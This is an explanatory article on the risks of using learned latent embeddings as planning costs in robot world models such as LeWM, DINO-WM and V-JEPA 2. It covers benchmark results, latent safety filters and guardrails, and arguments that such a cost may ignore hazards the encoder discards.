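# Risks of specifying goals as costs over learned latent representations

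## How a goal becomes a cost on embeddings

A latent cost measures how far a predicted outcome is from a desired one, using a neural network's internal representations of both. AI systems that plan, so far mostly real and simulated robots, choose actions that make this cost small. An older kind of controller uses physical quantities, such as the distance in centimetres between a gripper and a cup. A latent cost instead compares lists of numbers that a network has produced from camera images, and no engineer has assigned a meaning to any single entry.

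Photographing a cleared table is far easier than writing a formula for one. But using the photograph as the goal assumes that the table is clear whenever the embedding of the current image matches that of the photograph. Most of the disagreement about latent costs is about when this assumption holds.

### The parts of the system

An encoder is a network that turns an observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding or latent. The latent space is the space of all such lists. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small system called LeWM. Its encoder reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 colour values, to 192 numbers, so it has to discard most of what the camera recorded.

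A second network, the predictor, takes the current embedding and an action and forecasts the next embedding. The encoder and predictor together form a latent world model. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, reserves the term for models whose latent state summarises the world, changes over time and responds to actions. An image classifier also has an encoder, but it doesn't meet this definition because it does not forecast.

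The planner searches over action sequences. It runs each one through the predictor, computes the cost of the predicted result, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. LeWM's two networks have about 15 million parameters in total and train on a single GPU in a few hours, which is one reason so many experiments use its public weights.

### Training on recordings alone

LeWM learns from recordings of images and the actions taken between them, without rewards or task descriptions. This is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of the data from another, so nobody has to label anything. LeWM learns to predict what comes next in a recording.

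A generative model predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a co-author of LeWM, objected to this approach in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He argued that much of a video can't be predicted, such as the texture of a carpet, leaves in the wind, or ripples on a pond. The paper instead proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which encodes the next frame and predicts only its embedding. The prediction error is then a distance between the predicted and actual embeddings, and training can reduce it by producing an encoder that omits unpredictable details such as the leaves.

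In LeWM the full training loss is

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where z_{t+1} is the embedding of the next frame, ẑ_{t+1} is the predictor's forecast of it, Z is a batch of embeddings and λ is a weight, 0.1 by default. The prediction term alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding and every forecast is therefore perfect. SIGReg is a penalty against this collapse; it pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with equal spread in every direction.

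Neither term measures importance. Training favours embeddings that are predictable and varied, so a detail that is hard to predict may be dropped even if a user would care about it. LeCun acknowledged in a 2022 paper that the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what the representation keeps. To correct this, the same paper proposed adding output heads that predict variables known to matter for a class of tasks. LeWM has no such heads.

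The decision to ignore pixels has some experimental support, at least for one block-pushing task. When Maes and colleagues forced LeWM's embedding to hold more of the picture by adding a pixel-reconstruction loss, success on that task fell from 96% to 86%, although the second figure had a spread of 7.5 points.

### One planning cycle in LeWorldModel

LeWM receives a goal only after training, as an image of the desired end state. With both networks frozen (their weights no longer change), it then plans as follows.

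1. The encoder converts the current camera image into an embedding z_1 and the goal image into the goal embedding z_g.
2. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution. Each candidate consists of five blocks of five actions, so the planning horizon of 5 covers 25 steps in the environment.
3. The predictor rolls each candidate forward, one block at a time, using its own last forecast as the next input: ẑ_{t+1} = pred(ẑ_t, a_t). No new image enters.
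4. The planner scores each candidate by C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where ẑ_H is the last predicted embedding. In words: subtract the two lists entry by entry, square the 192 differences and add them up.
5. The planner keeps the 30 candidates with the lowest cost, refits the mean and variance of the Gaussian to them, and draws 300 new candidates from the refitted distribution. It repeats this 30 times on the block-pushing task and 10 times on the others.
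6. The mean of the final distribution becomes the plan. The agent carries out all 25 steps, takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general-purpose search technique that needs no gradients. With 30 iterations, it examines 9,000 imagined futures to produce one plan. The *LeWorldModel* project page reports that this takes about one second, compared with 47 seconds for DINO-WM, an earlier world model built on a large pretrained image encoder. The method is not guaranteed to find the best plan, and it works less well as the number of possible actions grows.

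C depends only on the last predicted embedding, so it doesn't penalize a plan for knocking over a glass in its third step unless the broken glass changes that embedding. LeCun's 2022 design instead added up a cost over every predicted state.

The second property is that only the order of the costs matters. The search uses costs only to sort candidates, so multiplying every cost by ten, or taking its square root, yields the same plan from the same random draws. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states that "nothing but the latent distance decides the ranking". A latent cost can therefore be badly calibrated and still work, provided that it ranks better outcomes ahead of worse ones. But a small ranking error can be enough to miss the goal. In an example from *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), the top-ranked candidate had a latent distance of 0.614 and missed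 the goal, while a candidate at 0.627 reached it. A single case shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on the encoder and the task.

Other latent planners work in the same way with different settings. Many execute only the first action before replanning, which gives errors less time to accumulate. The approach can also achieve better results than LeWM's. In October 2026 Balestriero, another co-author of LeWM, introduced *LeWAM*, which trains a generator of plausible actions together with the world model, so the search no longer starts from random motion. On tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, LeWAM succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On tasks that take many steps, the rates were 46.2% and 10.9%.

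### Push-T and TwoRoom

Two of LeWM's four test environments recur in the experiments on latent costs, and both are deliberately simple.

Push-T is a two-dimensional world in which the agent, a blue dot, has to push a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. The agent can't grip or pull the block, so turning it takes some planning about where to make contact. The training data are 20,000 expert episodes averaging 196 steps. LeWM reached 96% success, compared with 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM, an earlier JEPA with a more complicated training loss.

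In TwoRoom, a red dot has to travel from one room to a point in the other through the single door in the dividing wall. Maes and colleagues trained on 10,000 episodes, averaging 92 steps, from a noisy scripted policy that heads for the door and then for the target. The task is useful for studying costs because two points on either side of the wall can be almost adjacent on the screen but far apart by the route through the door. LeWM did worse here than both DINO-WM and PLDM, even though this is the easiest of the four environments. Maes and colleagues suspect that the SIGReg penalty is the cause, because it spreads embeddings over 192 dimensions when the position of a dot has only two.

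The remaining environments are Reacher, where a two-joint arm must match a target pose, and OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube in three dimensions.

The way the tests pick goals limits what their success rates can show. Each problem takes its start and goal from the same recorded episode, with the goal 25 steps after the start, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it, enough for two full plans. The goal is therefore always reachable, and its image always comes from the same simulator and camera as the training data. A user's photograph of a cleared table, taken on another day in different light, would be a harder test. Later work keeps to this protocol. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses it with 50 fixed problems per environment, so each problem accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. Singh (2026),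 in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, also runs a stricter version of TwoRoom in which the goal is 100 steps ahead, four times the planning horizon.

The simulator checks whether an attempt succeeded without using the latent cost. In the version of Push-T that ships with JEPA-WM, another set of latent world models, an episode succeeds when the agent and block are within 20 units of their goal positions and the block's angle is within π/9 (20 degrees) of the goal angle. The planner has no access to this check, but researchers can use it to measure how well a low cost predicts reaching the goal, which they can seldom do outside a simulator.

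### Four forms of latent objective

LeWM's cost is the simplest of several related costs. The others differ from it in where the target comes from and in how much of the scoring is learned.

**Distance to a goal embedding.** This is the form just described, though the list of numbers can be much longer than LeWM's. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts from a frozen image encoder, I-JEPA, that divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each with 1,280 numbers. The raw cost is the mean of all 327,680 squared differences. The formula weights every patch equally, so a patch of wallpaper has the same weight as one showing the object the robot is meant to move.

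**Cosine similarity to a text embedding.** Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings u and v and ignores their length: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so distance and cosine rank outcomes identically. The larger change is that the goal is now a sentence, which requires two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption land close together. CLIP is the best-known pair, and researchers have used its similarity scores as rewards for learning agents. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of methods that break long tasks into parts, lists embedding similarity as one way to use large pretrained models, along with asking a model for feedback and having it write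 the reward as code. Cosine scores also work with image goals. The robots in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) minimise one minus the similarity between the predicted view and a photograph of the destination.

A **learned head** is a small additional network that takes the embedding, sometimes together with the goal embedding, and outputs the score. Singh trained one without position labels to estimate how many steps separate two states. The training data were pairs of frames from the same recording, with the number of frames between them as the answer. The critic in LeCun's 2022 architecture is similar and learns to forecast future costs from past states and the costs that followed them. Reward models, the learned functions that supply the score in much of reinforcement learning, are also learned heads when they take embeddings as input.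 A head can correct a poor distance measure, but training it can introduce new errors.

**A guardrail cost** describes what the system should avoid, whereas the first three forms describe what it should bring about. The diagrams in LeCun's lecture *World Models* (2026) attach guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way and a task cost to the final one. Adding such guardrail costs would keep LeWM's planner from ignoring the broken glass.

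The usual way to build a guardrail is to train a classifier on the latent state, using examples people have labelled as failures. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a negative classifier output marks a state as a failure, and the system then works out which other states inevitably lead to failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint at run time with a picture of the situation to avoid, such as objects swept into the wrong part of a table. The system treats any state whose embedding is too similar to the picture's as a failure, and it overrides the robot's planned action if that action would lead to such a state. This vetoes actions rather than adding a term to a cost function, but it depends on the embedding in the same way.

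Raw similarity between the embeddings of AnySafe's world model often did not match what users meant by similar, so Agrawal and colleagues trained an extra network with labels to bring out the features relevant to failure. They also set the threshold from labelled pairs of states, to guarantee a chosen rate of caught failures. The guarantee covers the similarity score, but AnySafe applies the same threshold to its forecasts of future failure, which assumes that the errors in those forecasts are small.

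*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) distinguishes three designs by where safety labels enter: in a classifier or similar network added to a frozen world model, in the world model's own training loss, or in a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The choice matters because a safe and an unsafe state can share one embedding, and a filter that works on the embedding must then treat them alike. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) check safety outside latent space. Additional models translate the JEPA's forecasts into relative motion and the current image into the shape of the unsafe area, and a separate procedure tests the result against physical constraints with a margin for error. In simulated parking tasks, the system succeeded in 82% to 99% of runs, with no observed violations.

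| Form | What people fix | What training determines |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a goal embedding | The goal image and the distance formula | The encoder, and with it which differences between images count |
| Cosine similarity to a text embedding | The sentence and the similarity formula | Both encoders, and with them which images lie near the sentence |
| Learned head | The signal the head learns from, such as labels, scores or frame counts | The encoder and the scoring function |
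| Guardrail cost | Examples or labels of unsafe states, and how strictly to apply them | The encoder and usually a classifier or projection on top of it |

People also choose the training data and the network design in every case. But the encoder is in the right-hand column of all four rows, which complicates a claim LeCun made about the 2022 architecture. He said that the intrinsic cost, which contains the system's basic drives, is hard-wired and immutable so that learning cannot push the system towards bad behaviour. However, this cost takes as input a representation of the world produced by a trainable perception module, so the meaning of the input can change even though the formula stays fixed.

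### What is in dispute

Researchers hold three views of latent costs. LeCun and others hold that setting goals in a learned representation is the right design and a safer one, since the system acts only by optimising explicit objectives under explicit guardrails. Sceptics hold that a latent cost specifies only a point or region in the learned space, not a goal in the world, and that any connection between the two is incidental to training. A third view is that latent costs work if the task has shaped the representation, through labels, rewards or measures of what the agent can reach. The relevant evidence concerns six questions: whether training can rule out collapse; whether encoders keep the details that safety depends on; whether a smaller distance between embeddings means being closer to the goal; whether a goal embedding keeps its meaning after further training of the encoder; whether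 agents trained on an embedding-based score learn to exploit it; and whether an input can match the goal embedding while the goal remains unmet.

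## The case for setting goals in a learned representation

An engineer can specify what a machine should do by programming each behaviour by hand, training the machine to copy an expert's actions, or having it infer the expert's goal from those actions. The engineer can also write an objective and let the machine search for actions that meet it. In the 2022 position paper, LeCun preferred an objective to hand-written behaviour. An objective is easier to write and copes better with surprises. For example, a scripted routine for clearing a table may fail when somebody has moved a chair, while a planner with the same goal can look for another way round.

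### The cost module

LeCun's proposed agent acts to keep a single number low over the long run. He calls this number energy and describes it as a measure of discomfort. For a state s it is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), where IC(s) = Σ u_i · IC_i(s) and TC(s) = Σ v_j · TC_j(s).

Here s is the encoder's output for the current observation, or the predictor's forecast of a later one. IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of fixed terms. For a robot, these could include excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery. LeCun also suggested terms for curiosity and for social drives, so that a robot would find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody knows how to write terms that would produce such motives.)

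TC, the critic, is the trainable part and predicts later intrinsic costs. A robot's critic could learn to assign a high cost to rolling towards a fire before any sensor registers heat. This lets the planner account for consequences beyond its horizon without simulating them.

Neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost, partly to prevent what LeCun calls "behavioral collapse", which resembles the collapse of an encoder. If the agent could train this cost, it could learn to give every state a low value, and its actions would then make no difference to the cost. The critic can safely be trained because the intrinsic cost supplies its targets.

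The terms IC_i are immutable, but a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u_i and v_j for the current task. The formula puts no lower limit on these weights. A fixed aversion to human pain would not influence a plan made while its weight was zero.

The planner sums this cost over every predicted state, F = Σ C(s[t]). The guardrail costs in LeCun's April 2026 lecture also apply at every step, and he gave each level of a hierarchy of plans its own guardrails. In his example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the upper level minimises the distance to Paris and gives the level below the subgoal of minimising the distance to the airport.

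AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded with several colleagues, is also pursuing this programme. Its website describes systems that will plan actions "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails", but doesn't specify what the guardrails will measure. It lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses.

The safety argument depends on when the objective takes effect. Reinforcement learning builds an objective into a policy's weights during training, so changing it later usually means training again. A planner evaluates its cost every time it chooses an action, so a new guardrail applies from the next plan. In the lecture, LeCun advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

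However, the 2022 architecture has a second mode of acting. Because planning is slow, LeCun proposed training a policy network to reproduce the planner's choices, so that the agent can perform a practised skill without a search. In this mode the agent picks its action without using the world model or the cost, so any caution it shows is behaviour the policy has learned to imitate. Planning was supposed to replace this reliance on imitation.

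### Why not compare pixels

A planner could instead predict the next image and compare it with the goal photograph pixel by pixel, but a pixel distance counts every value equally. Suppose the goal photograph shows a cleared table at LeWM's resolution, with 150,528 colour values. A forgotten cup that covers 20 by 20 pixels and differs from the tabletop by 50 brightness levels adds 3 million to the squared distance, while a cloud that darkens the whole picture by 5 levels adds 3.8 million. By this measure, a table with a cup on it in the original light is closer to the goal than an empty table in slightly dimmer light.

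An encoder can avoid this if it gives the cup more weight than the light. Maes and colleagues found some evidence that LeWM's encoder does something like this. They altered recordings and compared the model's predictions with what happened in them. When an object jumped to a random place, the prediction error rose significantly in all three environments they tested. When an object abruptly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. Lower sensitivity to colour is useful when the task is to push a block, but it would be a defect if the task depended on the colour of a warning light.

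LeCun also argues for embeddings because they can leave out unpredictable details. This should matter most over many steps, when a model feeds its own forecasts back in and its errors accumulate. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* with a simulated point that has to move to a target. They added irrelevant features and random noise to its observations, then trained two models with the same backbone, one to predict the future observation and one to predict its embedding. Both did about as well on short, easy problems. As the noise and the number of planning steps grew, the embedding model's performance fell less, and the gap was widest at 25 steps. Cui and colleagues chose how heavily the noise counted in the observation model's training, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters for real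 cameras.

### What goal-image planning has achieved

Most of the practical evidence comes from three systems that use the simplest latent cost, the distance to the embedding of a goal image.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) froze DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a large collection of pictures, and trained only a predictor, using recordings from each simulated environment. The planner solved 98% of problems in a maze, 96% in a world with a wall and a door, 92% with a two-jointed arm and 90% on Push-T, with 50 problems per task. It also had the best results of the four models they compared at arranging a rope and gathering loose particles into a square, although they ran only ten problems on each. DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstructing images, solved every maze and wall problem but only 30% of Push-T. Zhou and colleagues trained all the models without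 rewards, which put some of the others at a disadvantage. TD-MPC2, which relies on rewards to shape its embeddings, solved none of the problems in the first four tasks.

DINOv2 produces a separate embedding for each patch of an image. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing these with a single summary vector for the whole image, and success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. With an older image classifier as the encoder, it fell to 20%. The maze results barely changed. So a planner that minimises distance to the goal embedding can do well or badly depending on the encoder. A single vector can be enough, since LeWM later reached 96% with one, but LeWM had trained its encoder on recordings of Push-T itself.

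DINO-WM's performance also depended on how familiar the scene was. It succeeded on 82% of problems with the wall and door in new positions, but on 34% with blocks of unfamiliar shapes, still well ahead of the next best model's 18%.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the method to real robots. The team trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on internet video, then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, with no labels for tasks or success. The planner minimised the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal embeddings, each containing 360,448 numbers. The team tested the planner on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task per laboratory. The comparison model, Octo, learned to imitate human operators and received the same kind of goal image.

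| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but most of the gaps are large. These results are arguably the best evidence for LeCun's position, because nobody had trained the system for these tasks or in these rooms.

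For the pick-and-place tasks, however, the team broke each task into parts for the planner. They supplied three goal images in sequence, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the planner switched between them on a fixed schedule. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the direction of the robot's movements from the picture.

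The team plotted the cost for one reaching task. It was lowest for a movement in the right direction but about half the correct length. An error like this does little harm when the robot replans after every action, as this robot did.

*V-JEPA 2* also compares its model with Cosmos, a video-generation model that the team adapted for the same robots. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. The team scored both models' plans by latent distance, so the result reflects the speed and quality of the two predictors rather than a weakness of pixel costs. The faster predictor could also examine ten times as many candidates per round.

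LeWM's main contribution is efficiency. It encodes an image in about 200 times fewer tokens (the units its predictor processes) than DINO-WM, so it can plan up to 48 times faster. With equal computation, it did much better than DINO-WM on both Push-T and the cube task. Without that limit, DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task.

The success rates of all these systems depend on the search as well as the cost. When Maes and colleagues kept LeWM's networks and cost but replaced the cross-entropy method with plain gradient descent, success on Push-T dropped from 96% to 26%. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) improved the search instead, using gradients through the frozen LeWM to refine whole action sequences, and beat LeWM's own planner by 17.3 percentage points across four environments. So some latent planning failures happen because the search doesn't find a good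 plan, and a different cost wouldn't fix them.

Planning over long horizons remains a weakness. Cui and colleagues ran a version of DINO-WM on Push-T with planning horizons of 25, 50 and 75 steps, and the success rate fell from 64% to 24.7% to 6.7%. Combining embeddings from two depths of the network helped, but the best rate at 75 steps was only 14%.

### A bound on planning regret

These experiments leave open why a model trained only to predict embeddings should be any good at reaching goals. Cui and colleagues offered a mathematical answer. They define planning regret as the probability of reaching the goal observation with the best possible actions, minus the probability of reaching it with the actions the planner chose. For a plan of T steps they proved that the expected regret is at most

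2 · T · c · √R

where R is the training error of the world model, taken for the action on which it is largest. The constant c is the largest value of √(w(x_g|a) / w(x_0)), in which w(x_g|a) is how often the goal image follows action a and w(x_0) is how often the starting image occurs. The bound gets tighter as training improves, and looser in proportion to the length of the plan.

The proof relies on a particular training loss, which makes the inner product of a predicted embedding and an image's embedding approximate how often the action leads to that image, adjusted for how common the images are. For embeddings of length one, the prediction nearest to the goal embedding also has the largest inner product with it. So a planner that minimises latent distance picks, approximately, the action most likely to produce the goal image. The factor of 2 arises because the planner can score the best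 action too low or another action too high.

Several assumptions separate this result from LeWM:

- The loss prevents collapse with a term borrowed from contrastive learning and not with SIGReg. (A separate theorem, on what Gaussian-regularised training recovers about the world, bears on retraining.)
- The planner finds the true minimum of the cost, which the cross-entropy method does not guarantee.
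- Averaged over goals, the goal image is equally common after every action.
- For plans of more than one step, the same action from the same image always leads to the same next image.

Under the last assumption, the multi-step bound holds but is uninformative for any realistic camera. Cui and colleagues show that with an embedding of k numbers, R can't be lower than the sum of the squared singular values, from the (k+1)th onwards, of the matrix of adjusted frequencies. If transitions are deterministic, this matrix has a singular value of exactly 1 for every distinct image that can come next. With 192 numbers per embedding, R is therefore at least 1 once 193 next images are possible. Since c is never below 1, the bound is then at least 2T, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1 anyway. The one-step bound doesn't need determinism and can be informative where the singular values decrease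 quickly.

The argument still gives a reason to expect better prediction to improve planning. It also describes a tradeoff in choosing the embedding size, since a larger embedding lowers the minimum possible R but needs more data to train well. Even a tight bound would cover only the chance of ending at the goal image, not damage along the way or a goal image that fails to show what the user cares about.

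### Guardrails that researchers have tested

The planners in *DINO-WM*, *V-JEPA 2* and *LeWorldModel* have no intrinsic cost, critic or guardrail. *V-JEPA 2* does cap every movement at about 13 centimetres, but it does so because larger movements were unusual in the training data, and the cap applies to the action, not its predicted consequences. The social drives described in the 2022 paper are still only a proposal.

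Other groups have built guardrails on learned embeddings, and the closest to LeCun's diagram is SLS². In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a world model much like LeWM and added a small classifier that scores how safe an embedding is. The planner must keep every predicted state on the safe side of a threshold. In one task, a robot must move a cube without crossing a height limit, and in another, an arm must keep the angle of its second joint within a limit. Nath and colleagues report that SLS² was both safer and better at reaching goals than the planners they compared it with, in simulation and on hardware.

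The classifier is trained to recognize unsafe situations from labelled images, not through self-supervision. For each constraint, Nath and colleagues generated images of permitted and forbidden situations and labelled them with the simulator's rule. They then used conformal calibration to set the threshold so that a chosen share of the forbidden images held out from training, say 95%, were classified as unsafe. They calibrated the predictor's errors in a similar way, and the planner keeps a margin wide enough to allow for them. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the errors that occur while the robot is acting resemble those in the calibration data.

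SLS² also treats safety as a constraint, while LeCun's slides show guardrails as costs. The difference matters if the planner adds the costs together. If the quickest route to the goal saves 8 but breaks a glass, which costs 5, the planner breaks the glass. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends, for similar reasons, that planners distinguish rewards, safety costs and constraints. One system it covers, SafeDreamer, learns safety costs in latent space and balances them against reward, with a budget for the total safety cost. According to the survey, such methods may keep to the budget only on average if the learned cost estimate is inaccurate. It also notes that a cost for collisions alone leaves out spills, drops and excessive force.

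A further problem with using a failure classifier as a cost is that its score need not measure how dangerous a state is, because the classifier only has to separate safe states from unsafe ones. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* notes that such a classifier may give very different values to states that violate a constraint to a similar degree. A planner that trades this score off against progress would rely on differences that training never made meaningful. The classifier also can't make up for a missing sensor. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of a cooking robot that must avoid overheating food but has only a colour camera.

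JEPA-Shield, the parking system that plans with a frozen LeWM, provides the clearest measurement of what a guardrail adds. Kim and colleagues found that without the shield, 34.4% of their tractor-trailer runs were unsafe and 60.4% succeeded. With it, they observed no unsafe runs and success rose to 82.3%, presumably because a vehicle that has jackknifed can't finish parking. Across all their tasks, they observed no violations in 288 shielded runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

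JEPA-Shield's formal guarantee is narrower than that record. It assumes that obstacles stand still and that the plan the search selects is typical of the plans used for calibration. It covers the vehicle only at the end of each block of actions. Kim and colleagues note that the guarantee does not hold for all the candidates at once, and a search through many candidates may select those whose errors in predicted motion make them look better than they are.

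JEPA-Shield only partly supports LeCun's proposal, because it checks safety outside the latent space. Kim and colleagues chose this design because requirements such as avoiding obstacles and not jackknifing concern physical motion and geometry, "not similarity to a goal image".

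## The case that such a cost does not specify a goal in the world

Kim and colleagues moved JEPA-Shield's safety check out of the latent space because of what parking a trailer requires. Sceptics of latent costs have a more general reason for doing the same, and it needs no experiment. Let f be the encoder and C any cost computed from its output. Then

if f(x) = f(x′), then C(f(x)) = C(f(x′)).

Two situations with the same embedding always get the same cost. One may be safe and the other a disaster, but the cost gives the planner no basis for choosing the safe one. No choice of the cost function C fixes this, because its only input is the embedding.

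### A person in the aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot's view is x = (p, h), where p is the robot's position and h is 1 if a person is in its path and 0 otherwise. The encoder keeps only the position, so f(p, h) = p. The cost is the squared distance from the robot's final position to the goal position g. Two aisles of equal length lead to g, and a person is standing in the left one.

| Plan | View halfway | Embedding halfway | Final embedding | Cost |
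|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left aisle | (left aisle, 1) | left aisle | g | 0 |
| Right aisle | (right aisle, 0) | right aisle | g | 0 |

Both plans reach g and score equally, although the first one hits the person. The planner chooses between them by chance. If the cost also counted time and the left aisle were a second quicker, the planner would choose the left aisle every time.

The obvious repair is a guardrail cost G that applies to every predicted state along the way. The total cost of a plan is then

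J = C(ẑ_H) + λ · Σ G(ẑ_t).

Every term in J still takes an embedding as its input. G can put a high cost on the left aisle, which works today because the person is standing there. Tomorrow the person is in the right aisle, but the embedding of the left aisle is the same, so G steers the robot into the person. If G penalises both aisles, the robot never delivers anything. G can't penalise whichever aisle is occupied, because its inputs don't change when the person moves. Adding labels, using a larger classifier or increasing the weight λ doesn't solve this.

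A latent cost still specifies the set of all situations whose embedding equals the goal embedding, but the user who supplied the goal has a different set in mind. The cost's set includes situations where the robot reached the goal embedding after injuring someone. With a different encoder, it might exclude results the user would be happy with, such as a cleared table in evening light. Sceptics argue that self-supervised training does not guarantee that the two sets match.

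### How far a better guardrail can go

In practice, two camera images almost never have exactly the same embedding, so some trace of the person may remain. Agrawal and colleagues rely on such traces when they train an extra network to bring out features relevant to failure. This kind of network can amplify a faint trace but can't restore information the embedding has lost.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* extends the argument to embeddings that are similar but not identical. It groups similar embeddings and actions into cells and defines the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe ones. If 60 of 100 safe actions are in mixed cells, the filter must refuse those 60. Filters used in practice can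 make finer distinctions, so the theorem is useful for comparing encoders but does not set a limit on every classifier.

The accompanying experiment closely resembles the warehouse example. A ball moves through a maze with a block that only the camera can detect, and the test used 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is. The world model's embeddings of the two scenes in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes, and a filter trained on the embeddings made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

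Statistical calibration did not fix this. The team set the filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazardous actions, and it did so over all hazards, but it accepted 15% when the block caused the hazard. The guarantee is an average over all hazards, so good results with walls can hide poor results with blocks. With a separate encoder that read the image directly and was trained only on safety labels, the filter could tell 86% of the pairs apart.

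That remedy can't make up for a missing sensor. In the cooking experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With only a colour camera, the arm's safety filter failed in 85% of cases. With an infrared camera as well, the arm lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials.

A missing sensor is just as much of a problem for a cost computed from pixels, or for a human inspector who has only the photograph, so the shared-embedding argument is not specific to latent costs. Latent costs are distinctive because nobody decided what the encoder would discard, whereas an engineer who chooses a sensor usually knows what it can't measure.

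### When perfect prediction is no help

A latent world model that predicts well might seem bound to represent anything dangerous. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a counterexample. Its state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. Safety is measured by

S = 1 − x₁ − ℓ · x₂, with ℓ > 0,

and the system is unsafe when S is negative. The hidden coordinate x₂ grows exponentially from any positive starting value, but has no effect on x₁. If both coordinates start at zero they stay there, and S remains at 1 forever. If x₂ starts slightly above zero, S falls without limit. The embedding stays at zero in both cases, and the predictor forecasts it perfectly. An alarm triggered by prediction errors would therefore never go off. Mootz and colleagues prove that no other monitor can work either if it reads only the history of embeddings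 and actions.

The paper also identifies cases where a lossy encoder is good enough. If x₂ affected how x₁ moves, a monitor could work out the hidden value from that motion. If x₂ shrank over time, like the sway of a load on a crane, its effect on safety would stay within a range a designer could allow for. If the harm levelled off as x₂ grew, a cautious enough threshold would cover the worst case.

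Under such conditions, and with a latent safety measure that does not overstate the safety of a reference state for each embedding, true safety never falls below

−(Lγ/α + D).

The first term accounts for prediction errors. In it, γ is their maximum size, L is how steeply the latent safety measure can change, and α is the rate at which the controller lets that measure fall towards zero. D accounts for the information the encoder loses. It is the furthest that true safety can drop below the reference state's value among reachable states with the same embedding. A better predictor reduces γ but doesn't change D. For the warehouse robot, the person doesn't affect p until the robot hits them, so the robot's own motion reveals the lost information too late.

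### From indifference to harm

The argument so far shows only that the cost does not depend on what happens to the person. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when leaving something people care about out of an objective leads to active damage. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but limited resources force tradeoffs. The machine's objective covers only some of these attributes. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective covers, so the state would not have been optimal.

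Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The highest possible sum of the values themselves is 20, with each at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality reaches about 7.1 on both and zero on the other two, for a sum of 14.1. As the system optimises, the sum rises at first and then declines, so a short trial could make the objective look sound.

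The theorem assumes that more of a counted attribute is always better. The distance to a goal embedding does not fit this assumption, because it can reach zero, after which the planner gains nothing by taking more from anyone. The theorem applies better to a learned score with no upper limit. It also gives some idea of what happens when a planner is still reducing the distance and courtesy would slow it down. A robot whose cost omits people would never wait even a second to let someone pass.

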